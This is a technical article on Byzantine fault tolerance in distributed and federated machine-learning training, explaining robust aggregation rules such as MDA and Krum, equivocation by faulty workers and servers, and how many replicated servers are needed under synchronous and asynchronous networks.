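# Byzantine faults in both parameter servers and workers: why tolerating faulty servers is harder than tolerating faulty workers

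## Distributed training with a trusted server

Distributed training spreads the work of fitting one machine-learning model over many machines. In the parameter-server design, one machine, the parameter server, holds the model, and other machines, called workers, each use their own data to compute how the model should change. Using more machines makes it more likely that one of them will break or fall under an attacker's control. Since 2017, researchers have published many methods that allow training to work even when some workers send false values, but most of these methods require a fully trusted server. The problem is harder when the server may also be faulty, because a faulty server can corrupt the model itself. Much of the work on faulty workers with a correct server also applies to this harder case.

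### One training step

A model has d parameters, written as a vector θ. A loss function L(θ) measures how badly the model does its task, and training aims to find a θ with a small loss. The gradient ∇L(θ), also a vector of d numbers, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss.

The exact gradient would take a pass over all the data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes do with an estimate. At step t it draws a small random sample of training examples, a mini-batch, computes the gradient g_t on that sample alone, and sets

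θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η_t · g_t

where the learning rate η_t is a small positive number that usually shrinks as training goes on. The estimate is right on average but noisy. Averaging over b examples instead of one divides the standard deviation of the noise by √b, and the cost of the computation grows in proportion to b.

The b computations do not depend on one another, so n workers can share them. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard step as two rounds of communication. In the first, the server sends the current θ to every worker. In the second, each worker computes a gradient at that θ on its own mini-batch and sends it back. The server then averages the gradients and updates θ by the formula above.

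Federated learning is a similar setting in which the workers, called clients, are hospitals, banks or phones with private data. A client typically takes several SGD steps locally and uploads the resulting model instead of a gradient, and the server averages the models. The server has the same role in both settings.

### Byzantine faults, and who is behind them

Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease introduced the Byzantine fault in 1982, in a paper about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. A Byzantine machine may behave in any way. The term covers crashes, software bugs, defective hardware, lost messages and hacked machines, as well as a worker that follows its instructions exactly but uses maliciously labelled data. A machine that follows the protocol is called correct. There are n_w workers, of which at most f_w may be Byzantine. The designer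 has to fix f_w in advance, and nobody knows which workers are Byzantine.

A guarantee against arbitrary behaviour has to hold for the worst behaviour, so the usual analysis assumes that a single adversary controls all Byzantine machines. In the model of El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, the adversary sees the whole training set and every gradient and model sent over the network. It can make its own machines send anything or stay silent. It cannot change what correct machines send, and it cannot forge identities, because every recipient can authenticate the source of a message. Otherwise, one hacked machine could pose as a hundred, and a limit such as f_w would be meaningless. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis, 2019) also gives the adversary unlimited computing power and a fast private channel between its machines. Few real attackers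 would come close to this adversary's capabilities, but a method that tolerates it does not depend on guesses about what an attacker knows.

In a synchronous network, message delay has a known upper limit, so a server that has heard nothing from a worker when the limit expires can conclude that the worker is faulty and continue. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) has the server replace the missing gradient with a vector of zeros. An asynchronous network has no such limit, so the server cannot tell a slow correct worker from a silent Byzantine one. If it insisted on receiving all n_w gradients, it might wait forever, so it can wait for at most n_w − f_w of them. The number it waits for is its quorum, q_w. The f_w gradients it goes without may all come from slow but correct workers, in which case the gradients it uses include all f_w Byzantine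 ones.

### What one false gradient does

In a model with a single parameter, each gradient is one number. If four workers compute gradients of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the average is 1.05. With a learning rate of 0.1, the server lowers the parameter by 0.105.

If the fourth worker is Byzantine and sends −100 instead of 1.2, the average drops to −24.25 and the server raises the parameter by about 2.4. This step is in the wrong direction and 23 times as large as the step without the fault. The median of the four numbers (the midpoint of the two middle values) only moves from 1.05 to 0.95.

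A much less conspicuous number would also work. The three correct gradients add up to 3.0, so a fourth worker can make the average −1 by sending −7. More generally, Blanchard and colleagues proved that if the server combines the gradients by any fixed weighted sum with non-zero weights, a single Byzantine worker can make the result equal any vector U. It subtracts the weighted contributions of the others from U and divides by its own weight. Averaging is the case in which all weights are 1/n, so it tolerates no Byzantine workers.

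The remedy is to replace the average with a different aggregation rule, a function that combines the received vectors into one. One such rule is the coordinate-wise median, which sets coordinate j of the output to the median of the j-th coordinates of all the received vectors. If fewer than half of the vectors are Byzantine, each coordinate of the output lies between the smallest and largest correct values for that coordinate.

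Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) treats the vectors as wholes. Given n vectors, of which at most f are Byzantine, it goes through every subset of n − f vectors and works out the subset's diameter, meaning the largest distance between any two of its members. It keeps the subset S with the smallest diameter and outputs the average of that subset:

MDA(x_1, …, x_n) = (1 / (n − f)) · Σ_{x ∈ S} x

In the example, with f = 1, the three correct gradients have a diameter of 0.2, while any subset that includes −100 has a diameter above 100, so MDA outputs the average of the correct gradients, 1.0. MDA includes a Byzantine vector in the average only if it lies close to correct ones. The idea goes back to Peter Rousseeuw's 1985 work on robust statistics. MDA also benefits more from having many workers than the median does, because averaging n − f gradients cancels much of their noise.

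Its weak point is the number of subsets, which grows exponentially when f is a fixed share of n. With 20 workers and f = 8, there are 125,970. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept this because they consider the network, not computation, the bottleneck in distributed training. That seems reasonable for a few dozen workers, but it would not be for thousands.

### How many workers, and how much noise

In a synchronous network, both rules need a majority of correct workers, n_w ≥ 2f_w + 1. If half of the workers were Byzantine, they could send a coherent set of gradients from another training problem, and the server could not determine from the vectors which half was correct. In an asynchronous network, the quorum itself must have a correct majority, so q_w ≥ 2f_w + 1. Together with q_w ≤ n_w − f_w, this gives n_w ≥ 3f_w + 1.

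A majority of correct workers is still not enough, because their gradients are noisy and differ from one another. For SGD, the direction of the aggregated vector matters most. If g is the true gradient and F is the output of the aggregation rule, the expected value of F must have a positive inner product with g, since otherwise the step does not lower the loss even on average. Blanchard and colleagues include this condition in their definition of (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, which requires ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0 for some angle α below 90 degrees, plus a technical limit on how widely F may vary. One way to ensure a positive inner product is to keep the distance between E F and g below ‖g‖, so that E F lies in a ball around g that does not contain zero.

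*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) bounds the error of MDA. Let C be a set of n − f correct vectors and S the subset that MDA picked. The two sets have the same size and differ in at most f members, so their averages differ by at most f/(n − f) times the largest distance between a member of C and a member of S. Because n > 2f, the sets share at least one vector, so by the triangle inequality this distance is at most the diameter of S plus the diameter of C. The diameter of S is no larger than that of C, so the averages differ by at most 2f/(n − f) times the diameter of C.

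The same factor appears in the noise condition that El Mhamdi and colleagues state for MDA. For some constant κ above 1, at every step and for every correct worker,

κ · (2f_w / (n_w − f_w)) · √(E‖g_t − E g_t‖²) ≤ ‖∇L(θ)‖

The square root is the standard deviation of one worker's gradient estimate, and the right-hand side is the length of the true gradient. With 20 workers, one of them Byzantine, the factor is 2/19, so the standard deviation must stay below 9.5 times that length. With eight Byzantine workers the factor is 16/12, and the limit falls to three quarters of that length. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) uses √8 in place of the 2, which makes the condition about 1.4 times as strict.

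*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) shows what goes wrong when the noise is too large, using an example with one coordinate. Three correct workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, which has the wrong sign. It lies between correct values, as guaranteed, but those values straddle zero, and a minority pushing from one side can move the median to either end of their range. MDA would reject −4 and −2 as too far away, but it fails if both Byzantine workers send −0.2. The tightest group of three is then −0.2, −0.2 and −0.1, and MDA outputs about −0.17.

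Near a minimum of the loss, the true gradient shrinks towards zero but the sampling noise usually does not, so the condition eventually fails. Xie and colleagues show that for the median, in the worst case n = 2f + 1, the adversary can reverse the expected sign once every coordinate of the true gradient is smaller than σ/√(n − f − 1), where σ is a lower bound on the standard deviation per coordinate. In practice, then, a robust rule brings the model into a neighbourhood of a minimum, whose size depends on the noise and the share of Byzantine workers.

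El Mhamdi and colleagues tested MDA on image classification with 20 workers. The Byzantine workers used an attack known as "a little is enough", which shifts each coordinate of the gradient by a small amount. The attack had little visible effect when fewer than about a fifth of the workers were Byzantine. With eight, the most the team allowed, accuracy fell to around 40%, against 67% without an attack, although 8 of 20 is well within n_w ≥ 2f_w + 1. The team traced the loss to the noise condition, which did not hold in that set-up. Larger mini-batches helped, as the √b rule predicts, but the condition still failed with batches of up to 256 examples and only a quarter of the machines Byzantine. In a real deployment, the noise condition may well be the stricter of the two requirements, and an operator cannot check it by counting machines.

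### Krum and its successors

This line of work began in 2017 with Krum, which *Brief announcement* (2017) presents as the first aggregation rule for distributed SGD with a proof of Byzantine tolerance. Krum outputs the received vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and it requires n > 2f + 2.

Krum considers only near neighbours in order to resist a particular attack. Blanchard and colleagues first considered choosing the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Two or more Byzantine workers can defeat that rule. All but one send distant vectors that pull the overall mean out of the correct region, and the last sends a vector equal to the shifted mean. The server picks that vector because the mean minimises the sum of squared distances. Blanchard and colleagues also considered choosing the subset with the smallest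 diameter, the idea behind MDA, but rejected it because it requires exponential computation. Krum needs on the order of n² · (d + log n) operations, which is manageable even for large models.

Krum requires a much stricter noise condition than MDA. By the formula in the Krum paper, with 20 workers, one of them Byzantine, the proof needs a true gradient at least 6.5 times as long as the standard deviation of the estimates, while MDA needs one only about a tenth as long as that standard deviation. With eight Byzantine workers, the figures are about 28 and 1.3. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Krum can work when its own is not met. Still, in experiments by El-Mhamdi and colleagues with a batch size of 100 and one Byzantine worker, gradients met the condition for MDA but not the one for Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several of the vectors Krum ranks best.

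In a footnote, the Krum paper assumes that the parameter server is reliable and mentions replication as a classical way to keep the server from being a single point of failure.

Research on faulty workers has continued steadily. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, analyse the effect of designing for f̂ Byzantine clients when the true number is f. If f̂ is too low, the results can be arbitrarily bad. If it is too high, the best achievable worst-case error grows in proportion to f̂/(n − f − f̂). With 20 clients, all of them correct, preparing for eight Byzantine clients instead of one makes that factor nearly 13 times as large. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, address clients whose data differ, which makes an honest but unusual client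 hard to tell from a malicious one. Their server learns a weight for each client during training. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) returned to Multi-Krum to look for an optimal notion of robustness, and *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) extended the subject to language models. The two 2025 papers keep the assumption of the Krum footnote. A single server sends out the model, every correct client computes on whatever it receives, and the proofs assume that the server is correct.

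## What a faulty server can do that a faulty worker cannot

A company that trains a model in its own data centre may have good reason to trust its server, but organisations that train a model together have less reason to. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a hospital or bank whose branches train a shared model on sensitive data, and argue that the central server needs to withstand attacks just as the branches' machines do. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) studies hospitals that keep patient records on site and send updates to a central coordinator. If one of the hospitals runs the coordinator, a single break-in there could give an attacker control of both a worker and the server.

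A large company can sometimes act as the central party, but Boitier, Del Pozzo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fantastyc* that a group of collaborators may not have or want one. Edge networks place small servers close to the phones and sensors they serve. Many of these servers stand outdoors, and Qi, Ma and colleagues (2024) observe in *Fed-MS* that this makes them easier to attack than machines in a guarded data centre.

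### One adversary on both sides

The threat model has n_ps servers, of which at most f_ps may be Byzantine, and n_w workers, of which at most f_w may be Byzantine. El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate it with four servers, one of them Byzantine, and nine workers, three of them Byzantine. A single adversary controls all four faulty machines. It has the same powers as in the worker-only case and aims to keep training from reaching the result it would reach without interference. In their model of Byzantine edge servers, Qi and colleagues also let the adversary adapt its behaviour to the whole history of the training run.

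One adversary directs all the faulty machines, so it can coordinate a false model from a server with a false gradient from a worker. A limit on the damage from faulty workers that was proved assuming correct servers may therefore fail when some servers are also faulty.

### A false gradient and a false model

If F_s is the aggregated gradient at step s, the model after t steps is

θ_t = θ_0 − Σ_{s<t} η_s · F_s

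A Byzantine worker supplies one of the inputs to each F_s. A robust aggregation rule limits the effect of that input, and the learning rate scales the result down. Later updates also tend to move the model back towards the minimum, because the correct workers compute their next gradients at the displaced model. With the loss L(θ) = θ²/2, the gradient is θ, so a correct step with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies any displacement by 0.9, leaving about 12% of it after 20 steps. The worker can send another false gradient at every step, but each one must pass through the aggregation rule.

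The server holds θ_t, the result of all the steps so far. A Byzantine server can replace it with any vector, losing the work of every correct worker since the start. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, El Mhamdi and colleagues' paper on the LiuBei algorithm, notes that an adversary in control of a lone server "can write whatever it wants to the final model". If it does so after the last step, no later gradients will correct the error.

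A better aggregation rule at that server would not help, because a Byzantine server need not apply it. MDA's guarantee holds only if the server actually computes the rule's output. A Byzantine server can instead discard the gradients it collects and send out a model of the adversary's choice, no matter how many workers are correct. Qi and colleagues note that in federated learning, a Byzantine server can corrupt training even if every client is benign.

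The workers might detect a crude replacement, but a more careful one is hard to recognise. If the server adds η_t · F_t to the model instead of subtracting it, the model moves as far as in a correct step, but in the direction that raises the loss. A worker has only the old model, the new model and its own noisy gradient, so it cannot reliably infer the other workers' gradients. Over many steps the rising loss would reveal the attack, but an adversary could instead write a model that works well on ordinary data and fails only on inputs the adversary has chosen.

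This leaves two kinds of defence. One is to replicate the model on several servers, so that correct copies can outvote false ones. The other is to make the computation checkable, so that recipients can reject a wrong result. *PRoVeFL* (2026) combines a second server with a check. An adversary that controls one of the two aggregation servers can make the other accept a wrong result only with negligible probability.

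### How a Byzantine worker can split the servers

In a replicated system, each worker sends its gradient to all the servers, and each server aggregates what it receives and updates its own copy of the model. The workers then fetch models from several servers and combine them, for example by taking the coordinate-wise median. *Garfield* (2020), a software library for Byzantine-resilient training, also has each server fetch models from other servers and aggregate them with its own.

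The correct servers start with the same model. If they received the same gradients at every step, they would also end with the same model, apart from small rounding differences. Boitier and colleagues saw such differences between models of 500,000 parameters computed from identical inputs, and their servers accept models that differ within a small tolerance. A Byzantine worker can make the correct servers' models diverge by equivocation, which means sending different values to different recipients in the same step. This attack is impossible with a single server because there is only one recipient.

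Suppose there are four workers, one of them Byzantine, and two correct servers, A and B, that use MDA with f_w = 1. The model's only parameter is 10 on both servers, and the learning rate is 0.1. The correct workers send the gradients 0, 1 and 2 to both servers. The Byzantine worker sends 0.5 to A and 1.5 to B.

| | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients received | 0, 0.5, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 1.5, 2 |
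| Three gradients with the smallest diameter | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1, 1.5, 2 |
| Output of MDA | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| New model | 9.95 | 9.85 |

Both false values lie within the range of the correct gradients, so neither server receives anything suspicious. Each server also takes a step in the right direction. The average of the correct gradients is 1, which would have moved both models to 9.9. By the standards of the worker-only case, MDA has worked on both servers, yet the two models now differ by 0.1. If the same gradients arrived for ten steps, the difference would be 1.

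A faulty worker could send more extreme values, such as −0.99 to A and 2.99 to B. MDA would still include both, since each forms a group of three with a diameter of 1.99, just under the diameter of the correct gradients. Server A's update would be almost 0 and server B's almost 2, so A would hardly learn. Plain averaging sets no limit on this difference, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that MDA's outputs at two correct servers never differ by more than three times the largest distance between correct gradients.

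The servers could expose the equivocation by comparing what they received. Under state machine replication, they would also agree on every input and its order before using it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider this impractical for large models, because the servers would have to repeatedly exchange gradients and models of several hundred megabytes. Without such agreement, the models on correct servers will drift apart. In an asynchronous network, this happens even if no machine is faulty, because different servers may fill their quorums with different gradients.

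### How a Byzantine server can scatter the workers

A Byzantine server can also equivocate by sending a different false model to each worker. In the system that Qi and colleagues study, nobody would detect this, because the clients cannot talk to one another directly. A correct worker that uses a false model still follows the protocol. It draws a mini-batch, computes the gradient accurately and sends the same gradient to every server, but it has computed that gradient at a point the adversary chose.

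The LiuBei experiments used 20 workers, up to eight of them Byzantine, and four servers, up to one of them Byzantine. Each worker normally fetches its model from a single server, and the workers take the servers in rotation. If the workers used these models unchecked, the Byzantine server would supply about a quarter of the 12 correct workers, or three of them, in an average step. Those three and the eight Byzantine workers would then send 11 misleading gradients out of 20. MDA needs a majority of correct gradients, so it would lose its guarantee even though the numbers of faulty servers and faulty workers are both within their limits. LiuBei's workers therefore test each model before they use it.

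Taking the median of several models protects the workers better, but how well depends on how close the correct servers' models are to each other. Suppose a third server, C, is Byzantine, and each worker takes the median of the models from A, B and C. If A and B both hold 9.9, the median is 9.9 whatever C sends. After the equivocation in the example, however, A holds 9.95 and B holds 9.85. C can then make one worker use 9.95 by sending it a very high number, and another use 9.85 by sending it a very low one. It can also make a worker use any value in between by sending that value.

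How much this matters depends on how quickly the gradient changes with the model. Suppose the gradient rises by 5 for each unit increase in the parameter, and the correct workers' next mini-batches would give gradients of 0, 1 and 2 at the model 9.9. In the worst case, C sends the model 9.85 to the worker with the lowest gradient, 9.9 to the middle one and 9.95 to the one with the highest. Their gradients become −0.25, 1 and 2.25, and the diameter of the correct set grows from 2 to 2.5.

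MDA now accepts a wider range of values from the Byzantine worker, which can send a value just above −1.5 to A and one just below 3.5 to B. The updates are about −0.25 at A and 2.25 at B, so A moves in the wrong direction, to 9.975, while B moves to 9.625. If all three correct workers had been at 9.9, the Byzantine worker could have brought A nearly to a standstill but could not have reversed it. An adversary that cannot foresee the mini-batches would need some luck to achieve this, but a guarantee against arbitrary behaviour has to cover the case.

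### Why the two defences depend on each other

The example contains a feedback loop. A Byzantine worker separates the correct servers, and the gap between them lets a Byzantine server scatter the correct workers. Their gradients then spread out, which lets the Byzantine worker separate the servers further. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe part of this loop when they note that longer intervals between synchronisations of LiuBei's servers let the models on correct servers drift further apart and make it easier for a Byzantine server to trick the workers.

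In the analysis by El-Mhamdi and colleagues, the largest distance between two correct gradients is at most

l · Δ + (a term for sampling noise)

where Δ measures the spread of the models on correct servers and l is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change with the model. In the example, l is 5 and Δ is 0.1, which accounts for the extra 0.5 in the diameter. With a single correct server, Δ is zero and only the sampling noise remains.

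The noise condition for MDA limits how far correct gradients may scatter relative to the length of the true gradient. Drift between the servers adds to this scatter, and if they drift too far, the condition fails and MDA no longer protects against Byzantine workers. Larger mini-batches reduce the sampling noise but leave l · Δ unchanged. Drift does the most harm near a minimum, where the true gradient is short and a small difference between models can reverse the direction of a step.

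In *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026) consider the smallest ball that contains all the correct vectors. They prove that, with a majority of correct clients, the outputs of MDA and several other rules are at most c · r from the ball's centre, where r is its radius and c is a constant. The output is therefore at most (c + 1) · r from the average of the correct vectors. This holds for any distribution of data and any attack by the clients, but a Byzantine server that doubles the radius also doubles the permitted error. The bound also takes the correct vectors as given, so it does not establish whether the workers computed them at the right model. This problem does not arise in the paper's setting, which assumes a single server that aggregates correctly.

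Conversely, a defence against Byzantine servers can fail because it relies on correct workers. In Fed-MS, each client uploads its model to one randomly chosen server, which greatly reduces traffic. The servers average the uploads, and the clients filter the averages they receive. Qi and colleagues designed this for benign clients. Replacing the average with MDA would not be enough to protect it against Byzantine clients, because they need not follow the upload rule. With 50 clients, ten of them Byzantine, and ten servers, a server receives four correct models on average. If every Byzantine client uploads to all the servers, it also receives ten false ones. The Byzantine clients, though only a fifth of the total, would then supply a large majority of the models at a typical server, and the correct servers would send out false models.

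Schemes that let clients check the server's computation have the same difficulty. In *EIFL*, Liao, Li and Wang (2026) propose a scheme for untrusted servers that lets clients verify that the global model is the sum of their local models. The clients derive a random vector v from the server's reply, and each client reports the inner product of v with its own model. The reports should add up to the inner product of v with the global model. If the server has added a false vector δ to the sum, the two sides differ by the inner product of v and δ. A client that colludes with the server can add this amount to its own report, and the check will pass. The other clients cannot distinguish this from a case in which the colluding client had a different local model from the start. Liao and colleagues assume that clients do not collude with the server, and cite earlier work showing that verification is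 infeasible when they do.

A safety proof therefore has to cover faulty servers and faulty workers together, including the extra spread that faults on each side can cause among the correct machines on the other. Combining a proof that assumes correct servers with one that assumes correct workers is not enough.

### What the threat model leaves out

The adversary in this model wants to spoil the training, but a real one may prefer to steal data, and equivocation by the server is useful for that too. Many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the clients' updates to the server. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) shows that a malicious server can bypass this protection by sending different models to different clients. For example, if the server sent all clients but one models that made them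 return zeros, the sum would be the remaining client's update. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends checking that all clients have received the same model. This check would also make it harder for a lone server to drive the workers' models apart.

Replicating the server can even make data theft easier. In the system of El-Mhamdi and colleagues, every worker sends its gradients to every server, so an attacker who breaks into any one server can read every worker's gradients. Boitier and colleagues note that the attacker may then be able to reconstruct parts of the training data. They treat this as a separate problem and have the clients disguise their data before training.

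The model also assumes there are no fake identities, which is realistic for a few hospitals or banks that know one another. In an open network, where anyone may offer a server, an adversary could register more than f_ps faulty servers. Even without fake identities, the number of faulty servers can exceed f_ps if all the servers run the same software and one vulnerability compromises them all.

Finally, the model counts every worker equally, while many federated systems give more weight to clients with more data. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* describes Fed-ISIC2019, a skin-image dataset in which one dermatology centre holds 53.4% of the training images and the smallest holds 1.9%. If the server weights updates by the number of images, the largest centre has a majority of the total weight, even though it counts as a single worker in f_w.

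## How many servers are needed

Replication protects the model only if the correct copies outnumber the false ones, so tolerating f_ps Byzantine servers requires several times f_ps servers in total. The multiple is smallest when the network is synchronous and each worker collects models from all the servers. It rises if replies may be late, if workers fetch only one model to reduce traffic, or if the correct servers have to bring their models back together after they drift apart.

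### A majority in a synchronous network

In a synchronous network, a worker can ask every server for its model and wait until all the correct ones have answered. Suppose one of three servers is Byzantine and the two correct ones hold the model 9.9. If the Byzantine server sends 50, the median is still 9.9. With one correct server and one Byzantine server, the median is the midpoint, 29.95, and the adversary can move it anywhere by sending a different number.

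No other way of combining the two models would help. Suppose a worker receives model X from server A and model Y from server B. Perhaps A is correct and B invented Y, or perhaps B is correct and A invented X. The worker receives the same two models either way, so a rule that looks only at the models must give the same output. If it picks X, it fails when A is Byzantine, and if it picks Y, it fails when B is. A mixture gives the adversary influence in both cases. The argument also works for two groups of f_ps servers, so n_ps = 2f_ps is too few and voting needs

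n_ps ≥ 2f_ps + 1

The same limit applies to workers even when the server is trusted (*Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning*, 2019).

This is the price of voting, and a recipient with other evidence may need fewer servers, as PRoVeFL's check between two servers shows.

A bare majority of correct servers keeps the median within the range of the correct models, but it does not bring those models closer together. In the earlier example, a Byzantine worker left server A with 9.95 and server B with 9.85. Suppose A, B and a Byzantine server C exchange models, and each correct server takes the median of all three. C sends 100 to A, whose median is then 9.95, and −100 to B, whose median is then 9.85. Neither model changes, and C can repeat this at every exchange.

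Replacing the median with another rule would not solve the problem. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Merritt proved in 1986 that three machines, one of them Byzantine, cannot reliably bring their values closer together while staying within the correct range, even in a synchronous network. Their proof assumes that the machines do not use digital signatures. With signatures, A and B could show each other the two different models that C had signed, and both could then ignore C.

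### When some replies may never come

The quorum calculation for workers also applies to servers. In an asynchronous network, a worker can wait for at most n_ps − f_ps models, of which up to f_ps may be false. For the correct models to be in the majority, n_ps − f_ps must be at least 2f_ps + 1, which gives

n_ps ≥ 3f_ps + 1

With three servers, one of them Byzantine, a worker can wait for only two models, and one of those may be false. A fourth server lets the worker wait for three models, at least two of which are correct.

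In the sample program for replicated servers in *Garfield*, each server waits for n_w − f_w gradients and later for n_ps − f_ps models. The program needs 3f_ps + 1 servers if it combines the models by the median or MDA.

The synchronous threshold saves f_ps machines, but only if the assumed limit on message delay is right. If one of three servers is Byzantine and a correct one misses the deadline, a worker is left with one correct model and one false one. El Mhamdi and colleagues, who assume synchrony for LiuBei, argue that operators can usually predict a conservative limit. But a conservative limit lengthens the wait whenever a server fails to answer.

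### Why checking a single model takes more servers

LiuBei's practice of testing a single model needs n_ps ≥ 3f_ps + 1 even though the network is synchronous.

A worker that receives only one model in a step cannot compare it with others from that step, so one of LiuBei's two filters compares a number computed from the model with the same number for earlier models. The filter is set to accept a fraction (n_ps − f_ps)/n_ps of the models it checks, so it accepts n_ps − f_ps models on average over one rotation through all the servers. In the worst case, it accepts all f_ps false models and rejects f_ps correct ones, which leaves only n_ps − 2f_ps correct models among those accepted. These outnumber the false ones only if n_ps > 3f_ps. A filter this strict therefore needs as many servers as an asynchronous network does, because either can remove f_ps correct models from the count.

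El Mhamdi and colleagues present this as a trade-off. If workers combine models from every server at every step, 2f_ps + 1 servers are enough, but the workers have to download many more models.

### One more server for contraction

El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose ByzSGD for the asynchronous setting. Its servers work separately for several steps and then exchange models, and each server takes the median of a quorum that includes its own model. A quorum of 2f_ps + 1 is too small for this exchange to achieve contraction.

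Suppose there are four servers, one of them Byzantine, and the quorum is three. The correct server with the highest model, 9.95, receives one other correct model and 100 from the Byzantine server. The median of these two values and its own model is 9.95, whichever correct model arrived. The correct server with the lowest model, 9.85, receives −100 instead and stays at 9.85. If the Byzantine server always answers quickly enough to be in the quorum, the gap between the two correct servers never closes. The same happens with more servers, because when f_ps of 2f_ps + 1 values are false and lie beyond the correct ones on the same side, the median is the most extreme correct value on that side.

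ByzSGD therefore requires a quorum of at least 2f_ps + 2. With f_ps = 1, a server might hold the correct models 9.85, 9.9 and 9.95 and one false value. If the false value is 100, the median is 9.925, and if it is −100, the median is 9.875. Two servers that started 0.1 apart and received these models would end at most 0.05 apart. Since a server can wait for no more than n_ps − f_ps models, the larger quorum gives

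n_ps ≥ 3f_ps + 2

El-Mhamdi and colleagues state this requirement in the main text of their 2020 version. The notation list in the appendix gives 3f_ps + 1 instead, which is incompatible with the quorum sizes given beside it. With ten servers and f_ps = 3, the quorum would have to be at least eight, but a server could count on only seven models. One of their experiments uses these numbers, but it included no attacks, so its success is not evidence that ten servers are enough.

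In 2020, El-Mhamdi and colleagues merged the LiuBei paper into this work and raised the number of servers required for the synchronous version with filters to 3f_ps + 2.

### Five servers or nine?

The proof that ByzSGD's models contract contains a further condition that would make the algorithm much less efficient. The condition is needed because even the larger quorum does not guarantee contraction at every exchange. Suppose four of five servers are correct and hold 9.85, 9.85, 9.95 and 9.95. Each server at 9.95 might receive 9.95 from the other, 9.85 from one of the lower pair, and 100 from the Byzantine server, so its median is 9.95. If each server at 9.85 similarly receives 9.85, 9.95, and a very low value from the Byzantine server, its median is 9.85, and the correct servers get no closer together.

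The proof deals with this by assuming that every possible combination of arriving models occurs with at least some fixed probability ρ. For each coordinate, at least one combination shrinks the range of the correct models to three quarters of its previous size or less, whatever the Byzantine servers send. No combination can widen the range, so the correct models move closer together on average.

To construct the favourable combination, El-Mhamdi and colleagues split the correct servers at the midpoint of their range and let every server hear only from the fuller half, apart from its own model and any false ones. To make sure that this half is large enough, they assume that the quorum q is at most (n_ps − f_ps)/2. Together with q ≥ 2f_ps + 2, this implies

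n_ps ≥ 5f_ps + 4

That means nine servers are needed to tolerate one Byzantine server and 19 to tolerate three, whereas the stated requirement gives five and 11. In the 2022 journal version, El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the requirement as n_ps > 3f_ps + 1, which for whole numbers is the same as n_ps ≥ 3f_ps + 2.

A small change to the 2020 proof makes the extra condition unnecessary. Of 3f_ps + 2 servers, 2f_ps + 2 are correct, so one half of the range, say the lower, contains at least f_ps + 1 of their models. Let every server's quorum include f_ps + 1 models from that half and at least one other correct model, counting the server's own. Of the 2f_ps + 2 values in the quorum, at least f_ps + 1 then lie at or below the midpoint, and at least f_ps + 2 lie at or below the top of the correct range. The median is the average of the values ranked f_ps + 1 and f_ps + 2 from the bottom, so it is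 at most three quarters of the way up the range. It cannot fall below the bottom of the range, because only f_ps values are false. Every correct server therefore ends in the lower three quarters, the same contraction as in the original proof. In the example with five servers, every server's quorum includes both models at 9.85, and every server ends between 9.85 and 9.9.

The 2020 proof thus covers 5f_ps + 4 servers as written and 3f_ps + 2 with this change. With 3f_ps + 1, Byzantine servers that always answer quickly can prevent contraction altogether.

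The guarantee is weak at either count because it depends on chance in message delivery. If all five models always reached every server, the Byzantine server could keep the two pairs apart indefinitely by sending 100 to one pair and −100 to the other. The proof also shows only that an exchange reduces the expected spread by a fraction ρ/4. With five servers and a quorum of four, there are 256 possible combinations of correct models, so ρ is at most 1/256 and the guaranteed reduction is at most about 0.1% per exchange. With 11 servers and a quorum of eight, there are about 280 trillion combinations. The spread may actually shrink much faster, since many combinations bring the models closer, but the proof does not establish how fast.

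| Setting | Servers needed | f_ps = 1 | f_ps = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, workers combine models from all servers | 2f_ps + 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Synchronous, workers check one model (LiuBei) | 3f_ps + 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Asynchronous, median stays within the correct range | 3f_ps + 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Asynchronous, models also contract on average (ByzSGD) | 3f_ps + 2 | 5 | 11 |
| ByzSGD's 2020 contraction proof as written | 5f_ps + 4 | 9 | 19 |

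### Is one third the limit?

In 2020, El-Mhamdi and colleagues described ByzSGD's tolerance of one third Byzantine servers and one third Byzantine workers as optimal for an asynchronous network. With 3f_ps + 2 servers, the Byzantine share is 20% for f_ps = 1 and 27% for f_ps = 3, and it approaches one third only as f_ps grows. The 2022 version uses the phrase "asymptotically optimal", which fits the formula better.

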